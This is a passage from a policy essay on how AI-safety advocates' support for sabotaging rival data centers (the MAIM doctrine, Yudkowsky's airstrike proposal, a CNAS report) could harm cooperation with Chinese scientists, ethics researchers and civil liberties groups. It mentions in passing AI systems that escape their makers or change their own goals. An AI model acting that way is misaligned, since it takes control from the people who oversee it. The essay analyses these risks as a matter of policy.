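China's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), grew out of the same circle. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions centered on Tsinghua University in Beijing, and so far it mainly represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself. Its experts include Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, the State Council.

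Other contacts are closer to government. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, according to the center's essay collection *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Members of the two delegations also write together, as they did for Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. The first session took place during Xi's visit to the United States in late September, according to the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng. He also said that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and would hold another round in November (*China warns US against creating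 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026).

China would still worry about AI if all these contacts were lost. Premier Li Qiang told the "Summer Davos" meeting that the world risks "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulate too slowly (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*). In September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). One of the six is a threat to the political regime, a fear the movement doesn't share. Without the scientists' contacts, China would still have an AI safety policy, but fewer people on each side would understand what the other meant by AI safety. *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?*, by Cai Cuihong, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists cross-border technical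 communities among the things that moderate the rivalry, along with entangled supply chains and shared risks.

### How the cost reaches a scientist

A scientist who completely believes a foreign colleague may still have to stop working with them, because the scientist's position depends partly on what people at home think of the connection.

Suppose a Chinese professor advises ministers on AI and attends safety meetings abroad. The professor has influence because officials trust that the professor serves China. Some colleagues would like to weaken that trust because they want faster development or think safety talk is an American tactic. If a well-known foreign safety advocate endorses strikes on data centers, these colleagues can quote the advocate against the professor. The professor can explain that the advocate speaks for one faction and that the proposal has conditions, but would be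 arguing from a weak position. The professor would find it easier to decline the next invitation, send a junior colleague, or leave a joint statement unsigned.

Ties to the movement may also become a security problem for foreign laboratories. To work together on safety, laboratories have to share some information about how they protect their models, how they train them and what their tests found, and the same information would help a saboteur. If the people asking for it belong to a movement that supports covert sabotage, a laboratory has a practical reason to say less. The problem is worse for MAIM than for most proposals because the standoff is stable only if states can see into each other's projects. Its supporters are therefore asking for openness while giving rivals a reason to refuse it.

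The people with the closest ties to government would probably withdraw first, since they have the most to lose. They also make the meetings useful to the movement, so attendance could hold up while the attendees had less influence. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because people rarely announce that they turned down an invitation or why.

All of this rests on argument, since there is no known case of Chinese authorities or colleagues penalizing a scientist because a foreign partner supported sabotage. Singer and colleagues list hawkish attitudes in both countries among the obstacles to CnAISDA's work with the United States, but they mean the general climate. Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States face pressure from the American side, which the next section covers. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in global discussions, and a government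 with that aim is unlikely to keep its experts at home over one alarming paper.

### A resignation at Anthropic

The clearest recorded case of a scientist reacting to this kind of language happened at Anthropic, an American company that presents itself as focused on safety and employs many people in the movement. Yao Shunyu, a physicist not related to Andrew Yao, joined in October 2024 and did research for the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yao resigned on September 19, 2025, and started at Google DeepMind ten days later.

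Yao (2025) wrote in *My infant year as an AI researcher* that about 40% of the decision to leave Anthropic came from strong disagreement with the company's "anti-china statements," especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation." The other 60% was more complicated and involved internal information that Yao could not disclose. This is one person's account, and Yao still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI.

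Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the wording about China, but saw no way to stay and left. Yao hadn't concluded that these colleagues were hostile, so the reason wasn't a loss of faith in them. It seems more likely that being associated with Anthropic had become harmful to Yao, although Yao didn't mention any pressure from China and may simply have found the phrase insulting. Yao's next employer was also American, which suggests that Yao objected to Anthropic's statements and not to working with Americans.

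Support for bombing data centers would not necessarily drive away more foreign scientists than Anthropic's phrase "adversarial nation," which helped drive away Yao. That phrase describes a whole country, including the relatives and former classmates of people like Yao, and leaves out the United States. MAIM and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose target particular projects, including American ones. A Chinese scientist could reasonably find Anthropic's phrase more offensive than either proposal. The risk is that few people will learn that the proposals also apply to American projects.

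### How China answered the slowdown essay

A larger test of that risk came a year later, on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of the most advanced AI. He also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. He argued that America could safely slow down only as far as its lead allowed.

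The idea of slowing down AI development was already in the Chinese press. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) note in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies all said in June and July that safety might require it. Mainstream Chinese outlets gave some coverage to these statements, which led to no official response or major policy debate in China.

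Chinese officials responded to Amodei's essay within days. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering," and the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI," according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper and the source of the word "script" in Stan's title, read the essay as a plan to contain China disguised as a safety proposal. *China Daily*, a state paper for foreign readers, attacked the American habit of treating AI as a contest that only one country can win.

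Comparing summer with September is useful because the slowdown idea was present in both, while the measures against China were new. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official criticism dealt overwhelmingly with how Amodei and others talked about China, and only lightly with pacing. When a policy proposal comes with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party, they write, the party "will invariably focus on the attack, not the proposal." The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay was longer and more prominent than the earlier statements, other company heads backed it, and it appeared shortly before Xi's visit. Still, Sheehan and Zhuang's explanation for the difference is the most likely one.

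State media also quoted experts whom readers abroad may take to represent China's scientific community, though most of them weren't AI scientists. The table lists the six experts the *Global Times* quoted in two reports, one that Stan summarizes and one by Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

| Expert | Field | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang Ligang | Telecoms and technology commentary | Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead |
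| Xiao Qian | AI governance, Tsinghua University | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models |
| Liu Shaoshan | AI in robots, Shenzhen | An AI company that settles national security is "strategic infrastructure," not an ordinary firm |
| Ma Jihua | Telecoms | Each company wants the others to slow down while it keeps going |
| Li Yong | International trade | Talk of runaway AI gives companies an excuse for investments that haven't paid off |
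| Zhou Mi | International trade | Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others |

Only Liu works on building AI. The newspaper chose all six, and no one in China could easily have told it that Amodei was right. But Xiao Qian's presence is informative, because Xiao has spent years on these dialogues and wants them to succeed. Xiao also wrote the opening essay in the Tsinghua collection, which argues that the two countries shouldn't neglect cooperation on AI safety. Yet Xiao still saw a commercial motive in an American safety proposal.

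Another *Global Times* article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), reported experts' view that winning the race would not protect anyone from the risks of AI. People in the movement who mainly fear loss of control say the same. State media were using one of the movement's main arguments to criticize policymakers in Washington who put staying ahead of China before regulation. This suggests that Beijing objects much less to safety itself than to its use as a reason to hold China back.

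### Skeptics and open opponents

Sheehan and Zhuang found more skepticism than rejection outside the ministries and state newspapers. They read the wider Chinese coverage, much of which followed the positions of American executives, and talked to people in the policy community. Some skeptics doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential members of the policy community said privately that they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced AI and interested in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the community as a whole is far from embracing the idea. They don't count how many people held each view, so their study doesn't establish how common each one is.

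Skeptics who suspect American motives would take an endorsement of sabotage as confirmation. But those who think a slowdown can't work because a country might cheat could even find the threat reassuring, if it covered American cheating too. The damage therefore depends partly on which doubt is more common, and we can't tell that from Carnegie's evidence.

At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, Chinese AI scientists responded to essays that Amodei and Altman had published two days earlier, both saying that their companies had slowed some internal work. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions imposed "because of one concern or another." Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not a handful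 of executives. Gong's model was civil aviation, with strict safety rules but without slowing new technology. These accounts come from Faisal (2026), *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, which relayed reporting by the *South China Morning Post*.

Gao and Gong hold official or semi-official posts, so their remarks aren't free of politics. But unlike the ministries in September, neither is quoted as accusing the Americans of plotting against China. They disagreed about whether slowing down is a good idea, as many American researchers do. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports a similar point from Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't accept a pause on terms set by American firms. Careful language from the movement would not remove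 that disagreement, and it would be wrong to blame the disagreement on talk of sabotage.

Gao does think restrictions should apply to systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals. That is close to what the movement means by loss of control, and it fits the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024. The panel's moderator, Xue Lan, was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If Chinese and Western scientists can agree on rules for a narrow class of dangerous systems, the agreement would start with systems like these, and it would need the kind of technical exchange that fear of sabotage discourages.

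The state news agency's report on the forum, Xie Niu's *Experts and Scholars Gather in Hong Kong to Discuss Global AI Governance* (2026), omitted this dispute and quoted the hosts from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore on cooperation. A vice provost of the National University of Singapore said close work between universities helps build mutual trust. Officials evidently still wanted the forum to look like a success.

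### How China answered the CNAS report

Unlike Yao's resignation and the reaction to the slowdown essay, the CNAS report concerned sabotage, since Stokes wanted Washington to study preventive strikes on Chinese data centers.

Guancha (2026), a nationalist news site in Shanghai, covered the idea in *"Utterly Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centers* by September 4, the day after Stokes discussed it at an online event. The headline quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who said that attacking data centers over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between nuclear powers. Guancha itself added that a think tank's report isn't government policy, but that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. It also accused some American politicians and think tank staff of breaking the basic norms of international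 relations.

A day later, in *AI Expert: Wild Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows America Is Anxious*, Kankan News (2026) asked a researcher about the report. The outlet introduced the story by saying the report had exposed America's "black hand," but the researcher, Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, was much calmer. Peng said the report reflects an American current of thought that turns AGI into a weapon and tries to contain it like a nuclear bomb. Nuclear bombs are weapons, Peng said, but AGI will be the foundation of almost all future technology, as the internet is today, and nobody would call the internet a weapon. Peng thought the Americans were becoming impatient in the competition with China.

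Peng was one researcher speaking to one news outlet, Guancha, and the reply was about CNAS, a national security think tank that Guancha described as favoring tough competition with China. Neither Peng nor Guancha mentioned the AI safety movement.

No Chinese scholar appears to have published a direct reply to MAIM, but Peng's objection would apply to it. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, two political scientists in Shanghai, make a fuller version of the same case in *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy* (2025). They argue that comparing AI to nuclear technology exaggerates how alike the two are and misses real differences in what they are and how they affect the world. They also argue that the comparison treats relations between China and the United States as a repeat of the Cold War, which oversimplifies world politics and leaves out other countries. Su and Jia want scholars to study AI on its own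 terms so that China and the United States can find workable ways to govern it together.

MAIM, the scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, works only if both sides accept that a bid for superintelligence by one threatens the other's survival. If Chinese experts regard advanced AI as something like the internet, they will see an American threat to sabotage it as a threat against the whole economy, and will have no reason to see it as half of a balance that also restrains the United States. A supporter of MAIM could answer that Beijing will change its mind as the technology improves, and the worries of Li Qiang and Xue Lan give that answer some support.

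### What sabotage would add

Support for sabotage may do little further harm among Chinese officials who already call a slowdown proposal a Cold War script. This is partly because, in the credibility model, people who already expect the worst learn little from an endorsement. At the rates used in that model, an endorsement cuts a listener's confidence in the speaker's motives from 70% to 44%, but a listener who starts at 10% falls only to about 4%. Most of the damage would be among people who are still undecided, such as Carnegie's skeptics, and little of it among the editors of the *Global Times*.

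The record so far doesn't suggest large damage. Yudkowsky called for airstrikes on rogue data centers in March 2023, and Chinese figures still signed the extinction statement two months later. MAIM appeared in March 2025 and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares that September, and Andrew Yao still signed the superintelligence statement in October. After the CNAS report came out in August 2026, the two governments still held their first AI dialogue, and in late September Xie Feng spoke of the need to "jointly install guardrails and brakes."

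That is real evidence against large, immediate harm, but it has two limits. We can't tell from signatures and meetings who would otherwise have joined. More importantly, Chinese audiences may not have noticed the endorsements. MAIM is an academic proposal in English, and Yudkowsky is much better known in California than in Beijing. The Pakistan study in the previous section suggests that a true story does most harm when a hostile messenger spreads it. Guancha turned Stokes's remarks into a national story within a day, and it could do the same with a future endorsement by the director of the Center for AI Safety. Reporters would then probably ask the Chinese scientists who signed the center's statement about it.

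An endorsement from the movement could also do harm that the CNAS report couldn't. Chinese readers expect a security think tank in Washington to think about strikes on China, so they learned little about AI safety researchers from the report. If the same proposal came from people who run safety dialogues, it would raise doubts about the dialogues. The commerce ministry treated an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as evidence of what the United States was doing. Since the ministry didn't distinguish Anthropic from the American government, it may not distinguish the movement from the government either.

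Sabotage would also harm scientists more severely than export controls do. Chip controls slow a laboratory's work, and Chinese researchers have lived with them for years. A cyberattack would wreck that work, and a strike could kill the people doing it. Researchers can resent colleagues who favor export controls and still meet them at conferences, but few would be as tolerant of someone who thinks their workplace should be bombed under certain conditions.

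In the credibility model, accepting limits on your own side earns trust, but when Amodei's essay proposed slowing American companies, the Chinese state press still read it as containment. However, Amodei runs a company that stands to gain if Chinese competitors fall behind, and he asked for measures against China in the same essay. Yudkowsky and Soares sell no AI and ask for nothing against China alone, so they might well get a better hearing from someone like Xue Lan, if such a reader saw the whole proposal and not only the airstrikes.

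Endorsing sabotage would probably do the movement little further harm among officials and state media, who are already suspicious, but it could do a lot among a few dozen advisers who aren't. An endorsement might go unnoticed in a quiet year, but after a real act of sabotage against a Chinese data center, every earlier endorsement would become relevant to investigators.

### Scientists in other countries

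Much less is on record from outside China and the United States. A French technology site reported the CNAS discussion, and in Germany WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) called it a "crazy proposal" in its headline. Both covered a think tank outside the movement, and one German headline is little evidence of what German scientists think.

European, Canadian or Singaporean scientists would have less to fear at home than their Chinese colleagues, because no one is proposing to attack their countries' projects. But they could still be affected. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on remote access to data centers outside China, which implies that Chinese companies use some computing power in other countries. A government that wanted to stop a Chinese training run might therefore have to act against a data center in a third country, and Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the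 Gulf show that data centers can become targets in other countries' conflicts. Su and Jia say the Cold War comparison leaves out these third countries.

Third countries also host many of the meetings. The International Dialogues have met in Britain and Italy as well as China, and a Singaporean university helped to host the Hong Kong forum. Such hosts are useful because both sides accept them. A Singaporean university that wants Chinese guests has to consider how Beijing views its other partners, and a safety organization that publicly supports strikes on Chinese data centers would be an awkward partner. The organization could lose its invitation even if no one in China objected.

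## AI ethics researchers and civil liberties groups

The AI safety movement also needs allies at home, and two groups have reason to dislike sabotage even though they would not be its targets. AI ethics researchers study the harm AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance, badly paid labor and the concentration of power in a few companies. Civil liberties groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), defend people against abuses of state power.

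AI ethics researchers and civil liberties groups would object to endorsing sabotage for different reasons. Many ethics researchers already distrust the movement's motives, and they would take the endorsement as proof that they were right. A civil liberties lawyer who trusted the movement completely could still oppose giving any government the powers that sabotage requires.

### The quarrel over extinction

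In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "Stochastic Parrots," a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Gebru says Google fired her for raising concerns of this kind. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training, which Yudkowsky thought too weak.

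The four researchers objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as systems for telling real media from synthetic, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they said the harms are already here and result from what people and corporations do. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

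Part of the complaint is that reporters and legislators have limited attention, and a warning that everyone may die can crowd out a story about a man police arrested because of a faulty face match. The other part is that such warnings can shift blame away from companies. Ethics researchers argue that companies cause harm through choices that regulators could stop today. If the real danger is a future machine that escapes its makers, the makers start to look like fellow victims, or even the people best placed to save everyone.

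The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 made this worse, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that the organizers hadn't wanted to dilute the message with a long menu of interventions. The short text let people who disagreed about remedies sign, but it also let the heads of two leading AI companies sign without accepting any obligations.

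Gebru made the charge most bluntly at a 2023 online event, which Truthdig published as a transcript titled *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* She called the thinking behind the race a "secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations." By its logic, she said, a billionaire should spend his money and intellect on saving humanity, so he needn't worry much about racial discrimination in his own factory. She contrasted the talk of utopia with the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of the work.

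Her partner at the event was Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent about a decade promoting longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the far future. Together they coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share many members and a hope that technology will carry people far beyond human limits. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the people building it talk about "safety" to evade accountability.

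In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It covers people who disagree about how likely AI is to cause catastrophe, the question that matters most here. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres applies it both to Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everyone, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks the chance of doom is very low and that building AI is a moral duty. Torres argues that they want the same future and disagree only about the odds of reaching it.

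The quarrel depends partly on whether the extinction risk is real. In 2023 Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors could dismiss it as a worry about "imagined" digital minds, but AI has since improved so much that the word is harder to defend. If the risk is substantial, talking about it isn't a distraction. But Gebru's point about who gains from the talk doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, and endorsing sabotage would hurt the safety movement by making that point more persuasive.

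### How critics read the call for airstrikes

Yudkowsky's article in *Time* appeared in the same week as the Stochastic Parrots statement. *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023), which Torres wrote for Truthdig, was the longest reply to it from the ethics side. Torres had warned in 2021 that people who expect a future of almost infinite value could justify nearly anything to protect it. That warning was about ideas in academic papers. After a prominent member of the movement proposed military strikes at the risk of nuclear war, Torres concluded that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

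Much of the essay discusses a reply that Yudkowsky posted three days after the article. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population," with room to spare and a sustainable food supply. Torres found estimates of the minimum size of such a population ranging from 150 to 40,000 people. On that reading, Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die for a chance of "reaching the stars someday."

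That overstates what Yudkowsky wants. The reply describes the most that might be worth risking if the alternative is that everyone dies, and the article proposes a treaty first and conventional strikes only on those who defy it. Torres knows that the proposal is for conventional strikes and fairly asks what difference that makes if they end in nuclear war. Few readers would have got as far as asking that. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, gave them the conclusion without mentioning the treaty.

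Torres then connects state force with private violence. Torres had been sent the minutes of an invitation-only workshop on AI safety in Berkeley in late 2022, where participants had floated "be Ted Kaczynski" as a strategy and suggested mailing bombs to AI companies, followed by "lol." Torres had also received anonymous threats, including one that an "EA superhero" (effective altruism) would break Torres's kneecaps. Torres admits that it isn't clear how serious the workshop was, and nothing ties the threats to any organization. Yudkowsky denies ever having called for individual terrorism. This is weak evidence that the movement is dangerous, but it shows that at least one critic makes no sharp distinction between a government that bombs a data center under a treaty and a fanatic who mails a bomb, and treats every new endorsement of state force as part of a story about private violence.

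In one exchange in the essay, Yudkowsky was asked about bombing the Wuhan center that studied pathogens in 2019. He put the chance that it had caused the pandemic at roughly 50% and said the answer was probably yes, if it could be done in secret. If people were going to see it, he said, it was "not worth the credibility hit on AGI." The question was about a hypothetical time machine, and his answer was candid, but it gives critics who already suspect the movement of hiding its real views a reason to discount its public assurances.

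The objection also comes from inside the community. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that when a prominent member of the community calls for preemptive strikes, including against nuclear powers, it is time to take seriously the warnings about "naive utilitarianism," which means following a quick calculation to a crazy-sounding conclusion. Torres makes nearly the same argument from outside.

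Gebru, however, didn't bring up the airstrikes at the 2023 event, although it took place a few months after the article and Torres named Yudkowsky there as perhaps the best example of an AI doomer. She based her case on money, labor and corporate power. Torres remained critical after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025) says that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as soon as it can be controlled, so their ban would only delay the same utopia. The ban would shut down the most valuable projects of the companies Gebru criticizes, but Torres, her co-author, gave them no credit for that.

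### Who decides how safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that people who talk about AI safety have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and used it to speed the military's adoption of AI under weaker standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry.

They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of risk for nuclear power. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should only estimate how much harm a technology will do, and that elected representatives, regulators and the public should decide how much of it to accept. He saw it as a mark of an autocratic society when experts made that decision too. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people,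 roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

No government has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organizations have instead set their own risk tolerances, which they justify by an arms race with China and by "speculative 'existential' risks."

Much of Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence concerns terminology. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting, judged against a limit set in advance. At the strictest of the standard levels they cite, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies use the same term for arguments that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without specifying a numerical limit or a particular use. The companies also test general models on general tasks, which Khlaaf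 and Myers West compare to certifying "vehicles" without asking whether they are aircraft.

The familiar words then mislead buyers. An officer who reads that a model has a safety case may think it has met military standards and approve it for choosing targets or analyzing intelligence, though nobody has tested it for either. Khlaaf and Myers West fear unlawful targeting, new openings for hackers and civilian deaths. They also think this would weaken the United States against China, the rival that is supposedly the reason for the hurry. In the AI Now Institute's announcement of the paper, Khlaaf says the push is "placing life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability."

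The paper bases its argument on documents and doesn't measure how much safety talk has sped up any military purchase. It also treats "AI safety" as one camp. The charge fits a company that publishes a safety framework and sells to the Pentagon, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, covered in a later section, complicates even that case. It hardly fits MIRI, which wants nobody to build such models.

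### What sabotage would seem to confirm

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared a month before Khlaaf and Myers West's paper, and a reader of both could easily take it as an example of what Khlaaf and Myers West describe, though their argument isn't about sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a national security lens is the most effective way to look at AI, and they want "the broader Western world" to stay at the forefront. They call the adoption of AI-enabled weapons, and the careful use of AI in command and control, "increasingly essential for military strength," though they say humans must keep meaningful control of such systems. Still, the director of the Center for AI Safety was recommending both military AI and threats of sabotage in the same paper.

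His co-authors would also interest Gebru. Schmidt used to run Google, which she says fired her. Wang's Scale AI sold training data, much of it labeled by low-paid contractors abroad, and her institute studies how the AI industry treats such workers. None of this counts against the logic of MAIM, but anyone arguing that AI safety serves the powerful could cite the paper's authorship as evidence.

The paper also describes how physicists set a risk limit before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors admire this caution, since states racing to build superintelligence may accept a risk of disaster above 10%. Starr's followers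 would notice that two physicists set the limit for everyone alive.

MAIM leaves a similar decision to a few people. A rival's project becomes a target when it is "destabilizing," and Hendrycks and his co-authors list defining that threshold among the hard problems that states still have to solve. Governments would at least define it, but the evidence would come from intelligence agencies, and the public would probably see little of it.

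The two best-known endorsements expose the movement to different criticisms. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose supports the fear that the movement will accept mass death for its ends, but it contradicts the claim that safety talk serves AI companies. MAIM is open to the criticism that it serves companies and the military, but its case for force rests on the ordinary wish of states to survive rather than on a utopian goal. A careful critic would make only the criticism that fits each proposal. Critics who treat the movement as a single bloc, as the word TESCREAL encourages, will make both criticisms of all its members.

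### The powers a sabotage program needs

Civil liberties groups tend to judge a power by what the least trustworthy official could do with it, so its proposers' good intentions count for little. A sabotage program would need broad powers. According to Guancha, Stokes conceded that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to steal technological secrets. The program would therefore require a new apparatus, and parts of it would reach people in the United States.

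The most obvious power a state would use for sabotage is hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a spy could get into most AI companies through one undisclosed flaw in a common phone or workplace messaging app. If an agency keeps such a flaw secret so that it can use it, instead of telling the manufacturer, it leaves millions of other users exposed. In 2017 someone leaked a hacking tool that the NSA had built on a flaw in Windows, and within months other attackers had used it to disrupt British hospitals and the American drug company Merck. The EFF had sued the government in 2014 to find out how it decides which flaws to keep secret.

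Secret programs are harder to challenge in court. MAIM needs rivals to know that each side is ready to attack, but its milder forms of sabotage work best when nobody notices them. The public would therefore know that a program existed but not what it did. The ACLU lost a case for this reason in 2013, when the Supreme Court dismissed its challenge to a law that let the government intercept international communications without individual warrants. The plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had intercepted theirs. An engineer who suspected that an agency had broken into a phone to reach a colleague abroad would have the same difficulty proving it.

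Sabotage also needs insiders. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention "well-placed or extorted" employees who could sabotage a rival's work. If sabotage were mutual, foreign agencies would look for such people in American laboratories too, and the laboratories would respond with background checks, monitored messages and suspicion of anyone with family in a rival country. The paper also suggests that states collect information on the professional activities of rival companies' scientists. AI researchers publish together, change employers and move between countries, so files on Chinese scientists would soon include many Americans.

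Other safety policies raise these problems too. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty would need inspectors and records of who owns which chips, and the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* includes chips that report their location. American agencies already hack foreign targets. But a treaty's inspectors can work openly, under rules a court can read, and covert saboteurs can't.

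### The China Initiative

Researchers in the United States have recently faced prosecution as the government treated technology as a contest with China. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft, and ended it in February 2022. Prosecutors charged a number of academics with hiding ties to Chinese institutions, which is very different from spying. In January 2022 they dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

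Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2023), so it overlapped with the last months of the China Initiative. The answers below come from three sources: *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), a summary on the science news site Phys.org; a brief by SCCEI, Stanford's center for research on China's economy; and China Daily's *Chinese American scientists victims of coercion* (2023). China Daily is state media, but its article reports figures from the same survey.

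| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Finding it harder than five years before to recruit top international students | 86% |
| Not feeling safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worrying about collaborations with China | 65% |
| Considering leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoiding applications for federal grants | 45% |
| Fear of conducting research | 42% |
| Feeling unwelcome in the United States | Over a third |

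These numbers are high, but the sample probably inflates them somewhat, because people chose whether to answer and frightened scientists had more reason to. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023) notes that Xie and Lin chair the data and research committee of an advocacy group for these scientists. Nobody asked the same people these questions before 2018, and the hostility many Asian Americans faced during the pandemic may account for some of the fear.

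Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations listed on scientists' papers to track where they worked, a method that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to SCCEI. Departures had been rising steadily for years, so the program can't explain the whole increase, and most China-born scientists in the country still intended to stay. But the program, which was meant to protect American technology, seems to have pushed some of the country's best researchers to move to China.

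In 2015, before the China Initiative existed, federal agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, for allegedly sending China the design of a restricted device. The government dropped the charges after other physicists explained that his emails were about something else, and the ACLU later represented him in a lawsuit against the government. After spending years on that case, the ACLU will ask how a campaign of mutual sabotage would affect other scientists with colleagues in China.

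AI would be a hard test, because many of the people who build it in America come from China. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that in a government-run superintelligence project, a large fraction of the top researchers would "necessarily" be Chinese nationals. They also want to make immigration easier for AI scientists. If Chinese agencies were openly trying to recruit saboteurs in American laboratories, easier immigration would be among the first of their recommendations to be dropped.

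### Suspicion of critics at home

Security powers can also reach people who have nothing to do with AI research. In May 2026 *WIRED* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. The documents described anti-technology activists as an emerging threat, according to AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate* (2026). In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Owen (2026) says that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have amplified Americans who oppose data centers, and approves of House Republicans' inquiries into possible foreign sources of that opposition.

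Neither development follows from anything the movement has said about sabotage, and investigating foreign propaganda is legitimate. But both suggest how officials behave once they consider a data center a strategic asset. Residents who object to a data center because of their electricity bills can start to look like a rival's helpers, as can protesters who want AI development to stop, as much of the AI safety movement does. If the movement encourages governments to regard data centers as military targets, its own campaigners may be among those watched.

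### William Hartung's objection

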